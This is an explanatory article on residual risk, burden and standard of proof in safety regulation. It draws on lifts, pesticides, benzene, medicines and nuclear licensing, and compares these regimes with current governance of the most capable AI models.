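# Burden of proof and duties to explain residual risk in safety regulation

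## Residual risk and the duty to justify it

Safety regulation is the set of laws and official practices by which governments limit the harm that products, machines and industrial plants can do. Precautions reduce the chance of harm but never eliminate it, and engineers call what remains residual risk. A regulator who approves a medicine for sale or an airliner for flight accepts some residual risk, and someone has to justify accepting it.

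Regimes differ over who must answer for residual risk and what they must do to answer for it. Under some, a company may not start until it has shown that its product passes a fixed test. Under others, it must argue that a specific product is safe enough in a specific setting, and a regulator judges the argument. A much lighter rule requires the company only to state its own judgment of the risk and its reasons, after which it may go ahead. Medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors all need permission. Lawmakers have so far mostly asked the developers of the most capable AI systems for reasons instead, and people in the field disagree about whether that is enough.

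### What remains after the precautions

The usual definitions come from Guide 51, in which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly advise writers of technical standards on safety. The guide's third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A protective measure is any action or means that eliminates a hazard or reduces a risk. Residual risk is the "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented".

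In a new passenger lift in an office block, the hazard is a heavy car hanging in a deep shaft. The probability of harm depends on how many people ride in it, how often something such as a rope fails, and whether anything can then prevent injury. Under Guide 51, designers should first remove the danger by design, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users, because built-in measures tend to keep working while guards fail and people ignore notices. A lift designer can fit more ropes than the load needs, a brake that grips the rails when the car moves too fast, and doors that stay shut in front of an empty shaft. The residual risk is the chance that the ropes and brake fail together, plus many smaller risks such as tripping at the threshold.

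The size of the residual risk depends on whose precautions one counts. Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online vocabulary, distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the risk that remains after the user's. For a lift, the difference is largely maintenance, which is the owner's responsibility. IADC Lexicon's *Residual Risk*, an entry in the drilling industry's glossary, reproduces another ISO definition, with a note that residual risk can also contain unidentified risk. Any justification can cover only the risk that somebody has identified. The unidentified part is presumably small for lifts, which engineers have been building for well over a century, but it may not be small for a new technology.

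No regime requires residual risk to be zero, because nothing could meet that requirement. ISO/IEC say it is a misunderstanding to read "safe" as protected from all hazards, and they advise drafters to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet" so that buyers don't take the word as a guarantee. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace and industrial risk, made the same point to the general public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). It explained that "nil risk" does not exist, since a person who stays at home to avoid one danger faces others there, such as a house fire. Similarly, banning lifts would make everyone use the stairs and expose them to the risk of falling. Behrens and Özcan apply this point to AI in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. Only a complete prohibition would reduce the risk of harm from advanced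 AI to zero, and it would also prevent any good the technology could do.

### Acceptable and tolerable risk

If some risk has to remain, somebody must decide how much. ISO/IEC Guide 51 calls the permitted level "tolerable risk", meaning the level people accept in a given context based on society's current values, and defines safety as freedom from any risk above it. Calling something safe therefore involves a value judgment. Guide 51 lists factors that may inform that judgment, including cost-effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and says the level should be reviewed as technology improves. It treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms.

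British regulators distinguish tolerable risk from acceptable risk. The distinction goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so in 1988 and revised the document in 1992. In HSE's sense, to tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and to keep reducing it where possible. To accept a risk is to take it more or less as it stands. People ignore the chance of being killed by lightning, about one in ten million a year, whereas they might tolerate a nuclear power station next door on certain conditions.

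From this HSE derived three tests for industrial risk. A risk may be so great that the regulator must refuse it, or so small that no further precaution is necessary. A risk in between is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards such as chemical works, describes the same scheme as three regions of risk. HSE (2025) is republishing the framework and does not intend to change its principles, but their application is less settled. In the UK Government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), ministers promised that an independent expert panel would review how people interpret the framework in the nuclear sector.

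Outside Britain, "acceptable risk" is usually used more broadly to mean any residual risk that the responsible decision-maker permits under stated criteria. This includes what the British call "tolerable" risk, the portion that carries a continuing duty to look for improvements.

The 1992 document also gives a reason why anyone should owe a justification. Someone who goes solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend has chosen a risk of death of about one in a hundred a year. People who live below a dam did not choose the dam, and much of its benefit goes to others who live further away. Once society regulates such a risk, the people who bear it no longer make the decision. HSE observed that people want imposed risks to be far lower than the ones they take for themselves, and may well want to know how those risks are controlled. It concluded that the final judgment belongs to the people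 who bear the risk, with experts to advise them.

### Three ways to justify a lift

European lift law is an example of affirmative proof, a regime that forbids an activity until its proponent shows that it meets a set test. The test is a list of essential health and safety requirements in the European Union's *Directive 2014/33/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), known as the Lifts Directive. Fourteen European standards turn the list into engineering detail, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Lifts Directive 2014/33/EU* (2026). An installer who follows them gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume the lift meets the requirements those standards cover. A notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved, must take part in every case. The installer signs a declaration of conformity and fixes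 the CE mark to the lift only after the notified body has done its part.

An installer who passes this test has shown that the lift conforms, but has not measured the risk that remains. There is little evidence on how often conforming lifts hurt people. The European Commission found no official statistics on lift accidents anywhere in the EU and had to rely on figures that the manufacturers' own association chose to share.

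Now suppose that the installer wants a ropeless lift driven by magnets, and that no standard covers it. The standards are voluntary, and the European Commission confirms that a manufacturer may choose another technical solution if it meets the legal requirements. Without a standard to rely on, the installer has to argue that the lift meets those requirements by setting out how the car could fall, what prevents it, and what tests support this. This is part of what a safety case does, which is to argue in a structured way, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. But the Directive still fixes the requirements that the installer's argument has to meet. In a full safety-case regime, the installer would also have to persuade a regulator that the remaining risk is low enough for this lift, in this building, with these passengers.

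If lifts were regulated by a duty to explain residual risk, which they are not, the installer would write down what could go wrong, which precautions are in place and why the remaining risk seems acceptable. The installer would then publish the document and open the lift to passengers the same day. An inspector could criticise the reasoning and tenants could decide not to use the lift, but neither could keep it closed just because the reasoning was poor.

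Six questions show the differences and apply to any regime: who must speak first, what they must show, to whom, how convincingly, who decides whether they have shown it, and what happens if they haven't.

| Question | Prove that it meets the test | Argue that it is safe enough | Publish reasons and proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must speak first? | The installer | The installer | The installer |
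| What must the installer show? | That the lift meets the legal requirements | That this lift, in this building, is safe enough | What the installer thinks of the risk, and why |
| To whom? | A notified body | A regulator | The public, or an authority that receives the document |
| How convincingly? | Enough to satisfy each requirement | Enough to persuade the regulator of the whole argument | No set level |
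| Who decides? | The notified body, applying the test | The regulator, using judgment | The installer |
| What happens on failure? | No CE mark, and no lift in service | The lift stays shut until the argument improves | A penalty for a missing or false document, while the lift may keep running |

In every column, the installer must make the case first. This is a choice, since a law could instead let lifts run until an inspector or an injured passenger showed that one was dangerous. Lawyers call how convincing the case must be the standard of proof, and it matters most when the evidence is mixed. A notified body or a regulator is both the audience and the decision-maker, whereas under an explanation duty the public gets the reasons and the installer keeps the decision. The consequence of failing, in the last row, matters a great deal because a demanding test with no consequence protects passengers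 less than a rough one that can close the lift.

### Four sectors

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a drug. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines that go through the central procedure, and the European Commission grants or refuses the authorisation.

In aviation, the main decision is whether to certify an aircraft design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes this decision in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes it in the EU.

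Nuclear regulators decide whether an operator may build and run a plant. The American regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the British one is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over the licensing of nuclear sites from HSE.

Neither EU nor American federal law requires a licence before the most capable AI models are released, so the developer decides whether to release them. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of such models in the EU. For AI products in uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the method is closer to that for lifts. Products that follow CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026), would receive the same presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard.

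### Who sets the level and who demonstrates it

Behrens and Özcan, researchers at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, compared the civil nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries to find lessons for AI regulation. They picked industries that can harm the public, sometimes across borders, and that have well-developed ways of managing risk. For each industry they looked at three jurisdictions, such as the United States, France and Britain for nuclear power.

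They found the same division of labour in all four industries. Government agencies define what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Companies must then demonstrate, by methods the agencies prescribe, that they stay within that level. All companies of the same type in a jurisdiction face the same rules. The duty to demonstrate compliance continues after approval, through audits, licence renewals or side-effect monitoring.

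The details in their own survey are less uniform than that. American nuclear regulators work with numerical thresholds, while ONR judges each plant individually, and the British operator has to argue that any further reduction in risk would cost out of proportion to its benefit. The British agency sets the principle, and the operator first proposes how much risk is acceptable at its own plant. In medicines, the acceptable risk depends on the benefit, because a patient with a fatal illness may reasonably take risks that nobody would take to treat a headache. Most food businesses, by contrast, only have to register with the authorities, and only some categories need a licence, so a business that must demonstrate safety does not always have to wait for permission.

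The comparison describes how these regimes are meant to work but does not measure how much of their safety record comes from the division of labour, and in one of its examples the model failed. A company that must demonstrate safety usually also holds the evidence. Boeing had to show the FAA that its 737 MAX was safe, but it withheld critical information about an automated flight control feature, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed more than 300 people.

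Another objection is that AI is too unlike these industries for the comparison to help. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and often found this objection, on the grounds that AI is a general-purpose technology, its development is hard to detect, and people disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, since learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. This reply seems right for the six questions, which any regime has to answer, but it gives less support for copying the nuclear answers.

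Behrens and Özcan found the roles reversed in AI. Developers defined the acceptable level of risk themselves, often vaguely, and had no duty to demonstrate safety before release. Government institutes tested models only when a developer gave them access. One result was that companies set different limits for the same danger. On Behrens and Özcan's reading of the policies in force in late 2024, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have halted both development and deployment, while OpenAI would have halted deployment but might have continued development. The European Union and some American states have since put legal duties on such developers, but these are mostly duties to assess, explain and disclose. The developer is still the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

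## Burden of proof and standard of proof

A law can require a company to "demonstrate" that its product is safe enough without specifying what that involves. The company may only have to submit some evidence, or it may have to convince a skeptical official. Its evidence may have to be slightly stronger than the other side's, or close to conclusive. Lawyers have separate terms for these requirements, and without them people can easily misunderstand each other when they argue about who should carry "the burden of proof".

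The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Both are separate from the standard of proof, which may be "more likely than not" or something stricter. The default is whether the activity proceeds if nobody proves anything.

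A legislature can separately set the default, the burden of production, the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof. Suppose an inspector wants to close a lift that is already running. The default is that the lift keeps running if nobody brings a complaint. The inspector may bear the burden of production, and have to produce a report of a worn brake before anyone will hold a hearing. At the hearing, the owner may bear the burden of persuasion, and have to convince an official that the lift is safe. The standard of proof is how sure the official must be, for example that the lift is more likely safe than not, or that it is almost certainly safe.

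### Who loses a tie

American courts long used "burden of proof" to mean either the burden of production or the burden of persuasion. Congress used the phrase without defining it in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions. The Act places the burden of proof on the "proponent of a rule or order" unless another statute provides otherwise. Which of the two burdens this meant was disputed until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* in 1994.

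The case concerned compensation for sick and injured workers. In ruling on their claims, the Department of Labor applied a "true doubt" rule, under which the worker won if the evidence was evenly balanced. A judge used the rule to find that Andrew Ondecko, who had mined coal for 31 years, had black lung disease and was totally disabled by it. The justices struck the rule down by six votes to three. They read "burden of proof" as the burden of persuasion, which meant that a claimant must lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. They added that a standard of proof can apply only to a burden of persuasion. The usual standard in such proceedings, which they had settled in 1981, is a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not.

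Justice Souter made a good historical argument in dissent. The congressional committees that wrote the Act had explained the phrase as a duty of "coming forward" with evidence, which they placed on both sides. Both sides can have to produce evidence, but only one can lose when the evidence is evenly balanced. The majority replied that a duty to produce evidence does not rule out a further duty to persuade, and that on the Department's reading every agency could choose for itself which side loses in such cases.

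Ties matter because a judge who hears two credible experts disagree may be unable to choose between them, and Ondecko's claim depended on such a tie. Presumptions are a gentler way to help a party who has trouble proving something. Under one regulation, officials presume that a miner with black lung and at least ten years in the mines got the disease from the work, unless someone rebuts the presumption. The judge had used this presumption to settle another part of Ondecko's claim, and the ruling left such presumptions in place.

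### Pesticides: the objector starts, the seller must persuade

In American pesticide law, the burden of production and the burden of persuasion fall on different parties. A company may sell a pesticide only if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *The Hearings* (section 164.80 of title 40), whoever wants to cancel a registration must first present an affirmative case for cancellation. The "ultimate burden of persuasion" on every issue rests with whoever wants to keep the registration, normally the manufacturer. A companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Burden of persuasion in determinations under this part* (1985), places this burden "always on the proponent(s) of registration".

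Until Congress abolished the practice in 1964, a manufacturer could insist on registration "under protest". The government then had to register the product even if it was convinced that the product was dangerous, and could act only after sales had begun, by proving a violation. One supporter of the amendment argued in the House that great damage could occur while the government was still developing the data to remove a bad product. The amendment changed the default for a disputed new product from sale to no sale and moved the burden of persuasion to the manufacturer.

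*Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, decided by the federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 1976), tested the split. EPA had suspended most uses of two insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane, largely because they appeared to cause cancer in mice and rats. Velsicol, the only manufacturer, objected that the animal studies were not conclusive and that EPA should carry the ultimate burden. The judge who heard the evidence had recommended against suspension because he was "hesitantly unwilling at this time" to call the chemicals conclusively carcinogenic in animals. The head of EPA suspended them anyway, and the appeals court upheld nearly all of the order.

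A court reviewing an agency's finding does not decide the question afresh. The court reviewing EPA's finding asked only whether "substantial evidence" supported it, a test an agency can pass even when the evidence would also support the opposite conclusion. This standard of review is separate from the standard of proof the agency applies, and it gives whoever decides first a considerable advantage.

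Because the seller bore the burden of proof, EPA suspended use on a number of crops for which the record contained too little evidence that the benefits outweighed the risks. It let other uses, such as use on pineapples, continue for the time being after finding that the benefits were greater, exposure was minimal and good substitutes were generally lacking.

The D.C. Circuit gave two legal grounds for placing the burden of persuasion on the manufacturer. The first was that "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act meant only the burden of production, a reading the Supreme Court rejected in 1994. The second, which does not depend on that reading, was that Congress had shifted the burden in the pesticide statute itself, as the Administrative Procedure Act allows. The court also gave policy reasons. The manufacturer has, or should have, the relevant information, and Congress had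 made clear that the public was not to bear the risk of uncertainty about a poison.

Such a shift is open to challenge if no statute authorizes it. Sapper (2021), in *All the Tenacity of Original Sin*, argues that agencies still place the burden of persuasion on companies by regulation alone, and that this is unlawful. One example is a rule about underground storage tanks, under which EPA's appeals board made the operator of a closed tank prove that the tank was empty. Although the operator is in the best position to know, Sapper doubts that this justifies the burden of persuasion, because special knowledge may justify a duty to produce evidence but not a duty to persuade.

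### Benzene: the agency must persuade

Workplace safety law took the opposite position four years after the pesticide ruling. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces, cut the permitted level of benzene in air from ten parts per million to one. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had no direct evidence of deaths at ten parts per million. It relied on a general policy of assuming that a cancer-causing substance had no safe level unless someone demonstrated one, and of reducing exposure as far as feasible.

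The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, in the Benzene case. The leading opinion held that OSHA had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure at the old limit presented a significant risk to health. OSHA had instead required industry to prove that a safe level existed, which everyone conceded it could not do. The opinion contrasted OSHA's statute with pesticide law, citing *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, and reasoned that Congress knew how to shift the burden of proof and had not done so here.

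Fewer justices supported the passage on the burden than its fame suggests. Justice Powell did not join it, although he agreed that OSHA had a burden and had failed to carry it, which he called a close question. Justice Rehnquist voted against the limit on a different ground, that Congress had improperly delegated the choice to the executive. The later decision in *Greenwich Collieries* is stronger authority for the general rule that an agency seeking a new restriction bears the burden of persuasion.

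This test requires the agency to show that a "significant risk" is "more likely than not" to exist, but the risk itself can be a small chance of death. In the opinion's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, but a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene killed one person in a thousand. An agency can therefore meet the standard by being 51% sure that a hazard carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of death.

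OSHA may have been closer to meeting it than the result suggests. An industry witness had estimated that, on the most conservative assumptions, the old limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is one death a year for every 90,000 workers, or a risk of about one in 2,000 over a 45-year working life, half the risk in the petrol example. OSHA rejected the estimate as too uncertain and never argued that such a risk would be significant. The justices expressed no opinion on whether the evidence could have supported that finding.

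In dissent, Justice Marshall objected that an agency without good numbers would have to wait for deaths or else mislead the public with a meaningless figure. The U.S. Supreme Court's leading opinion answered that OSHA did not need scientific certainty. The agency could use conservative assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and so risk too much protection rather than too little. It could also decide which risks were significant, which the opinion accepted was largely a policy question. This freedom makes the agency's burden look manageable, but the ruling affected more than the regulation of benzene. OSHA's *Identification, Classification and Regulation of Potential Occupational Carcinogens; Conforming Deletions* (1981) removed the parts of its general cancer policy that conflicted with the ruling.

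The wording of the finding that a statute requires can decide who has to persuade the regulator, as Grandey (1974) pointed out about reactor licensing in *Public Intervention in Administrative Licensing and the Burden of Proof*. If officials may grant a licence only after finding the plant safe, the applicant has to persuade them, but if they must grant it unless they find the plant unsafe, the plant's opponents have to persuade them.

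### Weighing false approvals against false refusals

A decision-maker who acts under uncertainty may approve a product that is unacceptably dangerous (a false approval) or refuse one that is safe enough (a false refusal). A stricter test reduces false approvals but increases false refusals, so the right strictness depends on how bad each mistake is.

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the product is unacceptably dangerous. Let *L* be the loss from allowing a dangerous product and *B* the loss from refusing a safe one. Allowing the product has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, because the loss occurs only if the product is dangerous. Refusing it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Refusal is better when

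*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*).

The rule comes from the legal scholar John Kaplan's 1968 work on trials, and teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same rule with conviction in place of refusal. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) applies a version of it to criminal courts. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a judge should convict only when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. In safety regulation, by contrast, the worse mistake may often be to approve something dangerous.

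Suppose that a false approval would be nine times as bad as a false refusal, so that *B* = 1 and *L* = 9. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now suppose that the evidence puts *p* at 0.3, so the product is probably safe. Allowing it has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, against 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for refusing it. The regulator should refuse a product that is more likely than not to be safe. The usual legal rules give mixed results:

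| Rule | The product is kept out when | Result at *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Objector must show that danger is more likely than not | *p* is above 50% | Allowed |
| Seller must show that safety is more likely than not | *p* is 50% or more | Allowed |
| Objector must be at least 95% convincing about danger | *p* is 95% or more | Allowed |
| Seller must be at least 95% convincing about safety | *p* is above 5% | Refused |
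| Choose the smaller expected loss (*B* = 1, *L* = 9) | *p* is above 10% | Refused |

Under the "more likely than not" standard, moving the burden of proof from the objector to the seller changes the result only when the evidence is exactly balanced. If the probability that a product is unsafe is 0.3, the product goes on sale whoever bears the burden. Requiring the seller to show a 95% probability that it is safe would keep it off the market. A campaign to "reverse the burden of proof" may therefore achieve very little if it leaves the ordinary civil standard in place, and the standard often matters more than who bears the burden.

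The burden of proof still matters a great deal when the standard is demanding, as the two 95% rows show. It also matters when there is hardly any evidence, because the default and the burden of production then decide the case, and whoever has to produce evidence usually has to pay for it. A standard can be too high, however. If *p* is 7%, the 95% rule blocks a product even though allowing it has the lower expected loss.

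For a given *p*, a regulator needs to know only the rough ratio of *L* to *B*, not their actual values. At *p* = 0.3, refusal is better whenever a false approval is more than about two and a third times as bad as a false refusal. Estimating *p* is probably harder than estimating this ratio, especially for a new kind of product with no record of accidents.

Kaplan counted harm only from wrong verdicts, but Günther lists several scholars who reply that correct verdicts may also differ in value. The formula can account for this if *L* and *B* measure how much worse each mistake is than the correct decision would have been in the same circumstances. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, denies that "preponderance" means a probability above one half and proposes a ratio of probabilities instead. The difference would matter in a lawsuit where the two sides' stories leave out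 other possibilities. When a product must be either acceptable or not, a ratio above one is equivalent to a probability above one half.

A more serious limitation is that the rule's only options are to allow or refuse. Regulators often have others. They can ask for more evidence before deciding, or distinguish between uses, as EPA did when it permitted the same chemical for one use and suspended it for another. The formula also adds up losses regardless of who suffers them, although the people harmed by a false approval may gain nothing from the product.

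### How a statistical test can carry a burden

Much of the evidence in safety cases comes from statistical tests, and some critics argue that the usual kind of test imposes its own burden of proof. Adelman's *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* traces the argument to the economist Talbot Page, who made it about toxic chemicals in 1978. A standard significance test starts from a "null hypothesis", usually that the chemical has no effect. The researcher then calculates how often chance alone would produce results at least as striking as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. The researcher calls the result statistically significant and rejects the null hypothesis only if that probability is below a conventional level, typically 5%.

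This procedure limits the chance of a false alarm about harm to 5%, but it doesn't limit the chance of missing a real harm, and small studies often miss real harms. Suppose a chemical doubles the rate of a tumour in rats from 10% to 20%, and a laboratory compares 50 exposed rats with 50 unexposed ones. By the usual approximation, a test for an increase at the 5% level will detect the doubling only about 40% of the time. Even the expected result, ten exposed rats with tumours and five unexposed, is not statistically significant.

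A finding of no statistically significant effect means only that the study could not rule out chance. But many people read it as evidence that the chemical is harmless. Adelman points out that this mistake in effect places the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm. It can even undo a burden that the law has placed on the seller. If a company may prove safety by submitting a study that finds no significant effect, it has a reason to prefer a small study, which is less likely to detect harm than a large one.

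Environmentalists often proposed relaxing the 5% significance level as a remedy, on the theory that this lowers the burden of persuasion. Adelman criticises Carl Cranor and Kristin Shrader-Frechette, among others, for treating the two as equivalent. The legal scholars David Kaye and Michael Green had already objected that a significance level is not a burden of persuasion. It gives the probability of the data if the chemical is harmless, whereas a decision-maker wants the probability that the chemical is harmless given the data.

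The difference can be large. If 1,000 chemicals, of which 100 double the tumour rate and 900 have no effect, each went through the rat study described above, about 40 of the harmful ones and 45 of the harmless ones would produce a significant result. A chemical with a significant result would then have about a 47% probability of being harmful, not 95%. That is just short of "more likely than not" but far above the 10% threshold.

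Kaye and Green seem right about what the number means. But the critics have a point about practice, as Adelman grants, because researchers choose "no effect" as the starting hypothesis almost by default. Jerzy Neyman, one of the method's inventors, instead advised users in his 1950 textbook to decide which error was more important to avoid and to choose the hypothesis so that the test controlled that error. Relaxing the significance level is a clumsy substitute, since the number of missed harms also depends on the study's size and how common the disease already is. Relaxing it may produce many more false alarms and catch few extra harms.

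Adelman proposes equivalence testing, which the FDA already requires for showing that a generic medicine matches the original. The test starts from the hypothesis that the chemical's toxicity is at least some level *x*, and the company must produce data that reject it. Suppose *x* in the rat example is an increase of five percentage points. A result of ten tumours against five is compatible with an increase of more than 20 points, so the company fails the test and has a reason to pay for a larger study. Choosing *x* still requires a judgment about acceptable risk, but an agency can make it openly and in advance.

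Switching the test does not settle every case. When EPA's scientists assess a chemical, they compare many studies and ask how well each one controlled the doses, whether it used animals or people, and what else could explain the result. A badly designed study can produce a significant result, but its significance then counts for little. The rules for weighing studies can also tilt a decision for or against industry. In the benzene proceedings, OSHA's stated policy was to hold studies that found no harm to higher standards of method, which made safety harder to prove, whoever bore the burden of proof.

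## Proof before sale in medicines regulation

Medicines are the best-known example of affirmative proof. American law came to require proof before sale in two steps. After the first step, a drug could still go on sale if officials took no action.

### The Acts of 1938 and 1962

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938) barred companies from selling a new drug without first filing an application. The application had to contain full reports of the company's safety tests, along with the drug's composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label. It took effect on the sixtieth day after filing, though officials who needed more time could postpone that date until the 180th day at the latest. To keep a drug off the market, officials had to notify the company, offer it a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect.

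At such a hearing the company already bore the burden of persuasion on safety. Officials could refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", even if they had not found it dangerous. But if FDA did not object in time, the company could sell the drug without persuading anyone that it was safe, even if the reason was that officials were overworked.

The sedative thalidomide tested this arrangement. Its American distributor applied to sell it in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, repeatedly told the company that its safety data was incomplete, which restarted the sixty-day period each time. By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborn babies. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

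That October, the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) made FDA approval a condition of selling a new drug. FDA had 180 days to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing, and if it missed the deadline, the drug stayed off the market.

The amendments also required companies to prove that a drug works. FDA must refuse a drug if there is "a lack of substantial evidence" that it will have the effect claimed on its label. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including trials in patients, and must be good enough for such experts to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug has that effect. This definition is more specific about the kind of evidence than about its strength. It excludes testimonials from doctors, however many there are, but sets no minimum probability that the drug works.

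The same statute also uses "substantial evidence" in a second sense. A court hearing a company's appeal must accept FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and here the phrase has the same weak meaning as in the pesticide case. A company therefore needs stronger evidence to get its drug approved than FDA needs to defend a refusal.

### What a company must show today

The 1938 default still applies at an earlier stage, to clinical trials. Under the U.S. Code, a company that wants to test a new drug on people sends FDA its laboratory and animal results and the trial design, and may begin 30 days later unless FDA stops it. A trial exposes few people, under medical supervision and normally with their consent, so wrongly allowing one does much less harm than wrongly allowing a drug on general sale.

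To get a drug approved, a company must have tested its safety by "all methods reasonably applicable", and the results must show that the drug is safe under the conditions on the label. The company must also supply substantial evidence that the drug works, show that it can make the drug consistently, and propose a label that does not mislead. If the company meets all these requirements, the FDA must approve the drug.

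No effective drug is harmless, so "safe" has to mean that the benefit justifies the remaining harm. The statute requires FDA to use a "structured risk-benefit assessment framework" but gives no formula. Reviewers describe how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, the drug's benefits and harms, and how doctors could limit those harms, then judge whether the benefits are large enough.

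Lecanemab, a treatment for early Alzheimer's disease, was a hard case. In its main trial, with about 1,800 people, patients on placebo worsened by 1.66 points over 18 months on an 18-point dementia scale, and patients on the drug worsened by 1.21. The difference was statistically significant, but doctors still disagree about whether a patient would notice it. Scans showed brain swelling in about 13% of patients on the drug and 2% of those on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but in rare cases swelling or bleeding has killed patients. The FDA gave the drug full approval in July 2023, with the agency's most prominent type of warning and a schedule of brain scans.

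EMA's scientific committee considered largely the same evidence and in July 2024 recommended refusal, because it thought the benefit too small for the risk. In November it recommended approval, but only for patients who do not carry two copies of a gene variant that makes the swelling more likely. Both agencies accepted that the company had shown an effect, but they disagreed about how much residual harm an effect of that size could justify. More data on the same two outcomes would not have settled that disagreement.

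### Withdrawing an approved medicine

Under the 1938 Act, the burden of proof moved to the government once a drug was on sale. FDA could suspend the drug only if it found that new experience or tests showed it to be "unsafe", or that the application contained an untrue statement. The 1962 amendments added grounds that are easier for FDA to establish, and these still apply. FDA must withdraw a drug if new evidence, taken together with the old, shows that it "is not shown to be safe", or if new information shows a lack of substantial evidence that it works.

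The wording splits the burden much as pesticide law does. FDA must present new information and offer a hearing. After that, any gap in the proof counts against the company, and FDA need not show that the drug is dangerous or useless. If there is an "imminent hazard" to public health, the head of the health department may suspend a drug before holding the hearing, but may not delegate that power.

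Congress also applied the new test to old drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court (1973) explained that, without transitional rules, most drugs on the market would have violated the amended law unless experts generally recognised them as effective. Manufacturers whose drugs had gone through the 1938 procedure therefore got two years to develop proof of effectiveness, according to the Fourth Circuit's *USV Pharm. Corp. v. Richardson* (1972). USV sold products containing citrus bioflavonoid, a plant compound. It submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies, and FDA withdrew approval of the products.

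The European Court of First Instance took a different approach to a similar problem in *Artegodan GmbH and Others v Commission of the European Communities* (2002). The case concerned appetite suppressants related to amphetamine. In 1995 Germany raised concerns that they caused primary pulmonary hypertension, a lung disease that is usually fatal. The EU's scientific committee agreed the following year that they did. It also found that patients lost only two to five kilograms on average and regained the weight after stopping. One assessor noted that doctors often prescribed the drugs to young women who were not really obese, but that severely obese patients had no other medicine. The committee kept the drugs on the market with stricter product information.

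In 1999 the committee reversed its opinion. The known risks were unchanged, and the only new studies were too poor to add anything. But the committee now held that an obesity treatment must produce long-term weight loss, a requirement it said reflected a new medical consensus. The European Commission ordered national authorities to withdraw the drugs, and the manufacturers sued.

The manufacturers won, mainly because the Commission had no power to issue the order. The Court of First Instance added that the order would have been unlawful anyway. It said that a company applying for authorisation must prove that its medicine works and is safe, but need not prove this again while the authorisation lasts. Authorisations then lasted five years at a time. An authority that wants to withdraw the medicine during that period must show that a legal ground for withdrawal exists.

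As in the benzene case, this burden is lighter than it sounds, because the demanding standard applies to a fairly modest claim. The authority does not have to prove harm, only to produce "solid and convincing evidence which, while not resolving the scientific uncertainty", reasonably raises doubts about safety or effectiveness. If the doubts are serious and tip the balance of benefit and risk, the precautionary principle requires the authority to act.

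The evidence must normally be new, however, and the Commission did not meet this requirement. A change in expert consensus was not enough without new data, unless the authority explained in detail that its earlier assessment had been wrong. The judges reasoned that prior authorisation creates a presumption in the medicine's favour, and that doctors benefit from a range of treatments. But this rule protects old medicines that nobody studies. The manufacturer has little reason to run a trial that might end its sales, and the Commission told the court that producing new studies was not the committee's job. Five-yearly renewal was supposed to prevent this. In the United States, Congress solved the problem for the older drugs by changing the legal test.

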